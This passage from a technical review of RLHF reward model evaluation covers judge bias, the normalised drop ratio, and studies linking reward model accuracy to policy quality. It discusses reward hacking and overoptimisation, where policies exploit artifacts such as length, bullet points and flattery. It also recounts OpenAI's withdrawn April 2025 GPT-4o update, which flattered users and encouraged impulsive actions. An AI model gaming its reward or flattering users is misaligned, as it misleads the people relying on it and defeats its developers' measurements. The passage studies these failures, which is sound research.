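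A judge may also be biased towards particular models. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that language models favour their own writing and models trained on data from related models. This is a particular concern when the judge, or a closely related model, also labelled the preference data. The reward model then learns the judge's preferences, and a policy that exploits them is likely to win the judge's comparisons.

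Malik and colleagues still included AlpacaEval 2 in 2025. Some studies published in 2026 use newer judges. Fu and colleagues applied a length correction to verdicts from DeepSeek-V3. Wang and colleagues used two Gemma 4 models and showed them each pair of answers in both orders, so that any preference for the first answer would cancel out.

### People and checkable tasks

Human comparison is the closest measure of what RLHF is supposed to improve, but it is slow and expensive. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues used it to compare their policies. Human judges can also share the reward model's bias, since the reward model learned from people. As with test pairs, using new annotators doesn't remove a widely shared preference for long answers.

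For some tasks, a program can check the policy's answers by comparing a mathematics solution with the known answer, running tests on code, or checking whether a response follows an instruction such as a word limit. These checks are common in 2026. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) evaluates PPO-trained policies on eight benchmarks with reference answers or automatic checks, including GSM8K for mathematics, HumanEval for programming and IFEval for following instructions.

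Programmatic checks are the least likely to share a reward model's stylistic bias, but they can still share it. For example, IFEval includes instructions to write at least a certain number of words, which a long-winded policy follows more easily. Programs can also have trouble extracting the final answer from a response, which led Malik and colleagues to leave out one benchmark. The greater limitation is that these tasks cover only some of what a policy does, so its mathematics score can hold steady while its advice becomes more flattering or less honest.

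### The normalised drop ratio

A gain in gold reward is hard to interpret by itself, because some gold rewards are easier to raise than others and their scales differ. Wen and colleagues therefore compare the gain with what the same training achieves when it uses the gold reward directly. Their normalised drop ratio is

NDR = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)).

J is a policy's average gold reward. The starting policy is π₀, π is the policy trained on the proxy reward, and π* is the policy trained on the gold reward with the same method and settings. The ratio is π's gain in J over π₀ divided by π*'s gain. If π gains 1.2 and π* gains 2.0, the ratio is 0.6, so training on the proxy gave 60% of the improvement that training on the gold reward gave. A higher ratio is better. A ratio of 0 means that π did not improve, and a negative ratio means that π ended up worse than π₀, provided that π* improved.

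The ratio is a practical substitute for regret, which compares π with the best possible policy within a given KL distance. Nobody knows that best policy for a language model, and controlling the KL distance exactly is difficult, so the ratio uses π* instead. But π* is only the result of one training procedure, and if that training goes badly, the denominator becomes small and the ratio becomes unstable. An error of 0.1 in measuring π's gain changes the ratio by 0.05 when π* has a gain of 2.0, but by 0.5 when π* has a gain of 0.2. This may be one reason Wen and colleagues found more extreme ratios with PPO than with best-of-n.

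The capture index instead measures the fraction of a policy's proxy reward gain that had no matching gain in gold reward, so a low value is good. If the proxy reward of the same policy rose by 3.0, on the same scale as its gold gain of 1.2, the capture index would be 1 − 1.2/3.0, which is also 0.6. A developer can calculate it without training a second policy on the gold reward. Both measures inherit any bias in the gold reward.

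### Separating the reward model from the optimiser

A standing objection to judging a reward model by its policy is that a bad policy doesn't show whether the scores were misleading or the training failed to make good use of them. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that unstable training, poor settings or bad luck can make a good reward model look bad, and that a flawed one can look good if exploiting its artifacts raises the policy's measured performance.

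One way to test a reward model without optimising a policy against it is to use the preference data to build a series of policies, each closer to the preferred behaviour than the last, and check whether the reward model ranks them in that order. The tests of this method used grid-world navigation and continuous control, not language models. The method assumes that the preferred examples come from an optimal policy, which is hard to accept for chatbot data because the preferred response is often the better of two mediocre ones.

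Researchers usually answer this objection by changing the reward model and keeping everything else the same. Wen and colleagues used identical training settings for all ten of their reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) explicitly argues that because the policy model stays fixed, the ranking of results reflects the reward models. If nine reward models produce good policies and the tenth produces a bad one under the same conditions, the tenth reward model is the likely cause.

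This reply is convincing for best-of-n, where every reward model can choose from the same responses and no policy is trained. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, because the same settings may suit one reward model better than another. For instance, if two reward models score on different scales, they may exert very different pressure on the policy at the same β. The study of rent-seeking deals with much of this problem by using a common scale and repeated runs. Malik and colleagues tested whether too large a β explained why some highly accurate reward models produced poor policies under PPO. They repeated the runs with a smaller β, and the policies still performed worse.

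Even a well-controlled comparison of reward models holds only for the optimiser it used. Fang and colleagues' results show that reward models can perform almost equally well under best-of-n but very differently under PPO. If the judge shares the reward model's bias, the most biased reward model may produce the policy with the highest score. Using the same optimiser throughout does not correct this, so a different judge is needed.

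### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the updated model was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it launched a model update. Its offline tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues such as emotional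 reliance, but none of its launch checks tested for sycophancy. It had to choose between the positive measurements and the testers' vague unease, and it launched the update.

OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25. By April 27 it saw from early use that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

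OpenAI attributes the fault to which signals it rewarded and how much weight it gave each one, so this is not a case of a reward model overfitting to a preference dataset. OpenAI does not report that a reward model memorised comparisons or learned a pattern that failed on new data. The user ratings may have accurately recorded what people liked at the time.

The case is still relevant to evaluation because the A/B tests had much in common with the new reward. OpenAI says these tests use measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users rate agreeable answers highly, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and this looks like an improvement in a trial that measures ratings. OpenAI does not say which measures made the trial look positive, so it is unclear how much the tests and the reward overlapped. A short trial would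 also be unlikely to show how the model affected people who relied on it for months.

OpenAI has since said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good.

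## How well does reward model accuracy predict the policy?

Comparing reward models by accuracy takes little compute, but it is useful only if more accurate reward models tend to produce better policies. They do when their accuracies differ widely, and the correlation between accuracy and policy quality is stronger when the optimisation is mild. Among reasonably accurate reward models used for reinforcement learning, small differences in accuracy have predicted very little about the quality of the policy.

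### The first systematic test

In 2024, Wen and colleagues measured this link with their ten reward models, which they had trained with different shares of flipped labels. They used each model in turn as the gold reward and counted a proxy as accurate on a RewardBench pair if it ranked the two responses in the same order as the gold model. They then optimised a policy against the proxy on prompts from the same benchmark and measured the policy's quality with the normalised drop ratio.

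The Spearman correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. This statistic compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Kendall's τ was 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.47 for PPO. It is easier to interpret, because it is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. In a random pair of these reward models, the more accurate one therefore led to the better policy about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% with PPO.

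Accuracy was less useful for finding the single best reward model. For each gold reward, Wen and colleagues ranked the nine policies and gave the most accurate proxy's policy a score of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The score averaged 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with about 0.31 for a random choice. The most accurate reward model was therefore usually a good choice but often not the best. Reward models of similar accuracy also produced policies of quite different quality.

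These correlations are rough because all 90 combinations reuse the same ten reward models. In a separate comparison of KL penalties using the same reward models, the Spearman correlation for PPO without a penalty was 0.48 rather than 0.61.

The design probably also makes accuracy look more predictive than it is. Flipping labels at random mostly changes how many mistakes a reward model makes, whereas real reward models also differ in which mistakes they make. Wen and colleagues varied the reward models in two other ways, testing both with best-of-n. Training on different amounts of data gave a much weaker correlation than using base models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They suggest that the reward models trained on different amounts of data were too similar in accuracy for accuracy to distinguish between them.

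### What accuracy would predict if errors were random

There is a simple case in which accuracy would tell a developer everything. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Write σ_g for the standard deviation of the gold reward and σ_n for that of the noise. As the policy improves on the proxy, its gold reward rises by a fixed fraction of the proxy gain:

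gold gain / proxy gain = σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_n²).

Wen and colleagues expressed accuracy in the same model as an integral and evaluated it numerically. It simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − (1/π) · arctan(σ_n/σ_g),

and combining the two equations gives

gold gain / proxy gain = cos²(π · (1 − accuracy)).

A reward model with 70% accuracy would then turn 35% of its proxy gain into gold reward, one with 80% accuracy would turn 65%, and one with 90% accuracy would turn 90%. Two equally accurate reward models would produce equally good policies.

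Some of the measured best-of-n results clearly departed from this curve. Gold reward hardly fell as n grew when the gold reward model was trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped. Some of the proxies in the second case were about as accurate as proxies in the first. As with the 2022 overoptimisation curves, independent noise can't explain such a fall. So the reward models' errors did not behave like random noise, even though the experiment created errors by flipping labels at random.

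### Can a reward model be too accurate?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. To vary accuracy, they stopped reward model training at different points, from 2 steps to 5,730. They found the same pattern for every policy size and all three qualities, and concluded that very accurate reward models can cause overfitting.

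The experiment is too limited to establish a general rule that developers should stop improving their reward models at some point. Its most accurate reward models were right only 69% of the time for relevance, 77% for factuality and 70% for completeness, so it provides no evidence about reward models that are right 85% or 90% of the time.

Chen and colleagues judged the finished policies with three other reward models, which were only 70%, 78% and 71% accurate. A judge that is wrong on more than a fifth of test cases may misorder two policies of similar quality. The researchers also list a single random seed, and they looked for the highest score across many combinations of reward model and training length. If ten reward models produced equally good policies and the measurements were noisy, the most accurate model would come first only one time in ten, and the winner would usually have moderate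 accuracy.

Overfitting doesn't explain the result well either. The researchers measured accuracy on test data, where a reward model that had merely memorised its training examples would have done worse. A reward model could still have learned artifacts that also appear in the test data, but the researchers did not look for any. The variability of the rewards shows no consistent pattern. For relevance, the reward model that produced the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one, while for factuality it gave less variable ones.

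Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture. But their results suggest that raising a reward model's accuracy by a few points does not necessarily improve the policy, and larger experiments have since confirmed this. The results are no reason to choose the less accurate of two reward models when nothing else is known about them.

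### A plateau under reinforcement learning

RewardBench 2 allows a more direct comparison of best-of-n and PPO, because Malik and colleagues tested many of the same reward models with both. For best-of-n, they had an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 family write 16 responses to each prompt from seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the chosen responses. (Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line.)

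The responses came from a model chosen because it was fairly weak. Stronger models answered so many of the questions correctly that the choice among 16 responses made less difference. The correlation of 0.87 therefore applies when the choice of response makes a large difference.

Each PPO run started from the same Tulu model and used one of 17 reward models. The Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3.

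| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from a Tulu model, with training prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1, 22.1, 41.4 | 20.8, 39.7, 49.8 | 38.0, 54.2, 56.4 |
| Built from a Tulu model, with other training prompts | 2 | 65.8, 67.1 | 49.2, 50.0 | 58.5, 57.0 |
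| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

In the first two rows, accuracy was useful for ruling out poor reward models but not for ranking the rest. The three poor reward models produced clearly worse policies, and the worst of them damaged the policy badly. But once the benchmark score reached about 50, a further 19 points made no visible difference, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5. Malik and colleagues cite an earlier PPO study with a similar finding.

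The nine policies perform very similarly, though part of this plateau may come from the measurement. Reporting only the best checkpoint uses each reward model's most favorable result, and averaging over nine tasks can hide differences on individual tasks.

The three reward models in the last row, built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 responses, but under PPO they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Picking a reward model from a leaderboard could therefore lead to a poor choice. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B started from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training, so even a small mismatch mattered. Reward models trained on a different collection of prompts also did worse than the nine in the first row, though the drop was smaller.

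Across all 17 reward models, the Spearman correlation between benchmark score and downstream performance is about 0.79 for best-of-16 and −0.04 for PPO. The Pearson correlation for PPO is about 0.7, but it falls to about 0.2 without the worst reward model. Malik and colleagues found the same contrast between best-of-n and PPO on three other accuracy benchmarks, so it isn't specific to their own.

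Only five reward models had a mismatch of either kind, which is too few to establish a general rule. The 2026 study of rent-seeking found no clear penalty for using a reward model from another model family, but it can't rule one out because its reward models also differed in their training data.

### Correlations that rest on one reward model

Several studies from 2026 use generative reward models, which are language models that read two responses and write which one is better, often after explaining why. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of these models, Qwen3-14B, which is a general model they used as a judge, and RRM-32B, which is a specialised reward model. Their respective accuracies were 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments, and 87.9% and 88.5% on pairs from RewardBench 2.

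The researchers then used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter policy against each reward model. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the policy kept improving on outside tests of reasoning, programming, instruction following and general helpfulness. With RRM-32B, its average score on the same tests collapsed.

Lai and colleagues suspected that RRM-32B often chose the right response for the wrong reason. In their example, a user has just given a disastrous presentation, and a reward model correctly prefers a kind, practical response to a clinical one, but its explanation is that the kind response's bullet points are easier to scan. To measure how often this happened, they used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to compare each explanation with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

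The fidelity score counts a pair as correct only if both the verdict and the explanation pass. RRM-32B scores 74.7% × 0.41, or about 31%, and Qwen3-14B scores 44.5%. Across the trained policies, average performance had a Pearson correlation of 0.37 with accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.95 with the fidelity score. The contrast was similar on two other benchmarks.

The correlations apparently cover seven policies, and the collapsed policy accounts for most of the contrast. Without it, the correlation on HelpSteer3 is 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 also ranged only from 72.9% to 76.3%, too narrow a range for it to predict much, though the range on RewardBench 2 was wider (82.7% to 92.0%). Lai and colleagues trained two of the remaining six reward models specifically to give explanations that matched the references.

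The fidelity score did not always predict the policy's performance better than accuracy did. Training Qwen3-14B on correct verdicts alone raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5% but lowered its fidelity score from 44.5% to 40.1%. The resulting policy averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 from the untrained judge. Checking explanations is still worthwhile, because it exposed a bad reward model that could not be identified from accuracy, but one such case isn't enough to establish a correlation of 0.95.

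*Personalized RewardBench* has a similar weakness. In its 2,830 test pairs, both responses are of good general quality, but only one addresses what a particular user wanted. The paper tested six reward models on these pairs without giving them the user's history, then used each one to choose among 16 responses and to train a policy with PPO. The policy had only 0.5 billion parameters, and a larger language model scored its answers against each user's wishes. The starting policy scored 0.136.

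| Reward model | Average accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model produced the best policy, but the least accurate one came a close second. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. Two older benchmarks of personal preferences did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. The paper calls accuracy on the new benchmark "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will affect a policy, but these figures do not support that claim. With six reward models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant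 at the 5% level.

As in R-Align, a single reward model has a large effect on the correlations. Without InternLM2 1.8B, they rise to 0.70 for best-of-n and 0.90 for PPO. That model still belongs in the analysis because it is the kind of case in which accuracy misleads, but its large effect means that six reward models are too few to tell how common such cases are.

These figures also seem to contradict, though only weakly, the finding that accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results. The six reward models rank in the same order under both methods, except that two neighbours, Skywork V2 3B and 8B, swap places. The PPO results were also erratic. The policy trained with the 8B model scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and below 0.05 on the other two subjects.

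### Accurate judges that trained worse policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested a larger set of judges on creative writing. The gold reward came from a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on pairs of Reddit stories. This judge agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers used it to relabel other story pairs, then trained smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on these labels.

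Two kinds of judge were trained at each size. Answer-only judges learned to name the better story immediately, by imitating the gold verdicts. Thinking judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the gold verdict. The thinking judges were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size.

The researchers then used each judge to train a policy with online DPO. The policy writes two new stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, DPO makes that story more likely, and the process repeats with the updated policy. The researchers rated the policies with Elo scores calculated from the gold judge's comparisons.

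In seven of eight matched settings, the less accurate answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating. The average advantage over all eight was 126 Elo points, which means winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained by thinking judges also lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained by answer-only judges. In one run with a thinking judge, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

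Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the later version with 82.3%. This looks like the accuracy paradox again, but at higher accuracy and with much newer models.

Larger differences in accuracy still mattered. Training the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge raised its accuracy from about 60% to 83% and raised the peak gold rating of its policy from 542 to 803. However, the policy trained with the untrained judge declined less after its peak, and by step 460 it had a slightly higher rating.

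A serious objection to the comparison between the two kinds of judge is that the gold judge was itself an answer-only judge from the same model family, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges that have little to do with good writing. To check this, Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare stories from the peak policies in two settings. It chose the answer-only side's stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. In one of the settings, 94% of the stories from the answer-only side's peak policy began with the same line, yet the gold judge still rated that policy above its rival. The answer-only judges may have trained policies that the gold judge rated higher but that did not write better stories.

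The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the result doesn't show that written reasoning makes a judge worse at training policies. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning rewarded only the final verdict. In R-Align, training a judge that way raised its accuracy but made more of its explanations wrong. Raychev and colleagues considered a similar explanation for their thinking judges but did not test it.

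### When accuracy is informative

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from the range of reward models they compared. A correlation tends to be high when some of the reward models are very poor and low when all of them are decent. Wen and colleagues created a wide range by flipping labels, and RewardBench 2 included some reward models whose training labels were deliberately flipped. In R-Align, the accuracies on HelpSteer3 all lay within four percentage points of each other. When a developer is choosing between two well-made reward models, a lead of one or two points does little to predict which will produce the better policy. A very low score is still a good reason to reject a reward model, although this can occasionally discard a useful one, such as InternLM2 1.8B.

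How well accuracy predicts the policy also depends on the optimisation method. Best-of-n only ranks responses from the reference policy, much as an accuracy test does, while PPO moves the policy towards unfamiliar responses and also depends on the sizes of the scores. A KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, so it should make PPO more predictable. When Wen and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient from 0 to 0.05, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.67, though it fell to 0.63 at 0.1. However, the most accurate reward model became a less reliable guide to the best policy, as its average reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.40 at a coefficient of 0.05.

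Accuracy also predicts policy quality better when the test prompts resemble the prompts the policy will be used on. With best-of-n, Wen and colleagues found that policy quality on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.24 with accuracy on programming prompts. With PPO, accuracy on any category of test prompts was a poor predictor of policy quality on mathematics, and even accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of only 0.15. They suggest that training on one kind of prompt affects the policy's answers to others. When they had GPT-4o reword some of the test prompts, the correlation hardly changed for best-of-n, but for PPO it weakened steadily as they reworded more of them.

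How well accuracy predicts the policy depends more on the quality of the test responses than on whether they come from the policy's own starting model, which did not consistently help. For best-of-n, the most informative pairs compared a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, they compared a very good response with a middling one, presumably because PPO pushes the policy further and the reward model then has to tell good responses from better ones. An accuracy test full of easy pairs can therefore miss the errors that matter most in reinforcement learning.

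Testing more responses per prompt helps a little. With five responses instead of two, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Extra responses require more labeling. When Wen and colleagues simulated noisy annotators and held the number of pairwise comparisons fixed, adding responses still helped with best-of-n, up to a point, but gave no significant advantage with PPO.

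Malik and colleagues conclude from their results with mismatched reward models that a developer who plans to use best-of-n can reasonably download the reward model with the highest score. For PPO, they instead advise applying that reward model's training recipe to the developer's own model and prompts.

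## Why can equally accurate reward models produce different policies?

Accuracy doesn't measure much of what shapes a policy. It doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between scores, covers only the responses in the test pairs, and weights every misranked pair equally, even though some errors ruin a policy and others never affect it. Wang and colleagues had two reward models that were both 79.8% accurate, but policies trained with one learned to invent details, while policies trained with the other learned to avoid answering.

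### The size of the gaps

Multiplying every score by a positive constant c changes no ranking, so accuracy stays the same. But the optimal policy weights each response by exp(r/β), so multiplying the scores by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. At β = 0.1, a score gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by e³, or about 20. Tripling the scores raises that factor to e⁹, or about 8,100. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore produce different policies, as Lamparth and colleagues point out. Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores.

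Developers can remove differences in overall scale by normalising the scores. PPO implementations often divide the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. Lamparth and colleagues note that this multiplies the effective KL coefficient by the same standard deviation, which changes as the policy changes. The KL penalty can therefore become stronger or weaker during training even though β is fixed.

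Normalising also leaves the relative sizes of the gaps between a reward model's scores unchanged. Suppose the two responses in every test pair differ in true quality by at least 1 point. Two reward models score quality correctly, but one adds 0.1 for bullet points and the other adds 0.9. Neither bonus is large enough to reverse the ranking of a test pair, so both reward models are 100% accurate. When two responses are equally good and only one has bullet points, training against the first reward model at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the bulleted response by 2.7, while training against the second multiplies them by 8,100. Ordinary accuracy can't measure this difference because equally good responses have no correct ranking, but a policy regularly has to choose between such responses.

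### Responses that are rare in the test data

Accuracy is an average over a fixed set of pairs, and training moves the policy towards responses that may be rare in that set. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a limit on how much this can matter. If scores and true rewards both lie between 0 and 1, then for any policy

|average proxy reward − average true reward| ≤ C · √L.

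L is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution of its training data. C measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution. To calculate C, divide the policy's probability of each prompt and response by their probability in the training data, average the square of this ratio over the training data, and take the square root. C is 1 if the policy hasn't moved. (Developers can't calculate L from preference labels, because it requires the true rewards.)

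For example, suppose ordinary responses have true rewards close to 0.5 and the reward model scores them correctly. One response in 10,000 is of a worthless kind, with a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores it 1. This reward model is about 99.98% accurate on random pairs. L is 0.0001, so √L is 0.01. For a policy that writes only the worthless kind, C is 100 and the limit is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The reward model overrates that policy by exactly 1, so the limit can't be tightened without further assumptions.

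Reducing the error doesn't necessarily help. If the worthless kind made up one response in a million, L would be a hundred times smaller, but a policy that learned to produce it would be just as bad. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that bounding a reward model's expected error does not in general guarantee low regret.

Low error does limit the damage if the training data cover everything the policy might write. If every kind of response made up at least 1% of the data, C could not exceed 10, and the same L would limit the overestimate to 0.1. Real data can't cover every kind of response so evenly. Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in responses. Training the policy on the reward model's own prompts, as Nvidia did for Nemotron-Cascade, reduces only the prompt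 factor.

A KL penalty helps by limiting how far the policy moves, but how much it helps depends on β. In the example, the worthless kind of response scores about 0.5 above ordinary responses. The optimal policy writes it 1.5% of the time at β = 0.1 and 69% of the time at β = 0.05. The KL divergence at β = 0.05 is only about 5.7, because KL grows with the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become.

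Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalising the chi-squared divergence, χ², instead. It equals C² − 1 if the reward model's training data come from the reference policy, and it grows much faster than KL when a policy makes a rare response common. At β = 0.05 in the example it is about 4,700. Their guarantee starts from the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's responses. With gains measured in standard deviations of the scores on those responses, and for policies that write a single response per prompt,

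true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ.

If ρ = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy reward rises by 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is negative, so the true reward may have fallen. The guarantee is therefore of little use once a policy has moved far from the reference policy. At a χ² of 4,700, even a correlation of 0.99 guarantees an improvement only if the proxy reward rises by almost 10 standard deviations.

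Laidlaw and colleagues tested a χ² penalty in four settings, including RLHF and simulated traffic control. Policies trained with it were less sensitive to the penalty's coefficient than those trained with a KL penalty, and often reached a higher true reward. This supports using χ² instead of KL, but the developer still has to decide how far to trust the reward model.

### Random and systematic errors

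Under the noise model in the previous section, equally accurate reward models produce equally good policies. Accuracy is easiest to relate to real gain when noise and true reward have the same variance. The noise reverses the ranking of a pair only if the difference in noise is larger in magnitude than the difference in true reward and has the opposite sign. These two conditions are independent and each has a probability of 1/2, so the reward model misranks 25% of pairs and is 75% accurate. Half of any gain in proxy reward is then real, because true reward and noise contribute equally to a high score.

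This model can't explain the outliers in Wen and colleagues' best-of-n results, where gold reward sometimes fell. They suggest that these outliers reflect other forms of Goodhart's law, meaning other ways a measure stops being useful once someone optimises it.

One possibility is that the reward model's error is independent of true reward but heavy-tailed, so extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of true reward and both are light-tailed, lowering β raises true reward without limit, provided that true reward has no maximum. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence close to zero and are no better than the reference policy. Such a policy very occasionally writes a hugely overrated response. A response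 with a score of 10,000 adds about 1 to the average even if the policy writes it only once in 10,000 attempts, and it adds little KL divergence if the reference policy already wrote it almost that often. This cannot happen if the proxy reward is bounded.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were approximately normal, although its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of about 13 but gain only about 0.02 in average reward. This is decent evidence against heavy tails in these two models, but they are now old, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future reward models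 might be different.

Independent noise of any kind also can't make a policy worse on average than its reference policy. If the errors are unrelated to quality, a better response is always at least as likely to get a high score as a worse one, so selecting for high scores can't favour worse responses. The policy that Fu and colleagues trained on raw scores ended up winning 0.1% of comparisons with its starting policy, so unless the training itself broke down, its reward model's errors must have been related to quality.

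True reward falls only if the relationship between score and quality changes at high scores. Correlation between error and quality doesn't cause this change by itself. If error and quality are jointly normal and accuracy is above 50%, true reward rises steadily with the proxy, a case *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies as benign.

Equally accurate reward models can easily produce different policies when they treat an artifact such as length differently. Suppose longer answers are better up to 300 words and worse beyond that. One reward model always prefers the longer answer, and another stops rewarding length at 300 words. If every test response is shorter than 300 words, the two models rank all the test pairs alike and have the same accuracy, but the first can reward a policy for writing 1,000 words.

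An artifact is also easier for a policy to exploit than random noise. If a reward model overrates bullet points, the policy can learn to use them and earn extra reward on prompts it has never seen. If the overrated responses have nothing in common, finding one teaches the policy little about where to find others. A reward model whose mistakes come from a single artifact is therefore much more dangerous to train on than one that misranks the same share of pairs through scattered mistakes.

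### Scores that barely differ

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this with reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores across a policy's responses to the same prompt. If the policy's usual responses all get nearly the same score, reward variance is low, and the small differences in score change the policy slowly.

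They proved a lower limit on how long training takes. For the average reward on a prompt to rise by a given amount, whether proxy or true reward, the time needed is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3),

where V is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts at the start. If V is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. Low variance makes the gradient small, and Razin and colleagues show that it also keeps the gradient from growing quickly as training proceeds. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, while real training estimates gradients from samples.

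Accuracy does not measure V, so a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to improve the policy. Razin and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting where the policy has a separate parameter for each response, an almost completely inaccurate reward model can improve the policy quickly. It only has to score one good response far above all the others, even if it ranks the others wrongly.

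To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO for six epochs. A public reward model supplied the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of response pairs sampled from the policy and pairs from UltraFeedback, whose responses were written by other models. The sixth proxy was the gold reward with the gaps between scores compressed and the rankings preserved. They put all the rewards on a common scale, so the differences in variance do not just reflect larger numbers.

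| Share of training prompts with the policy's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

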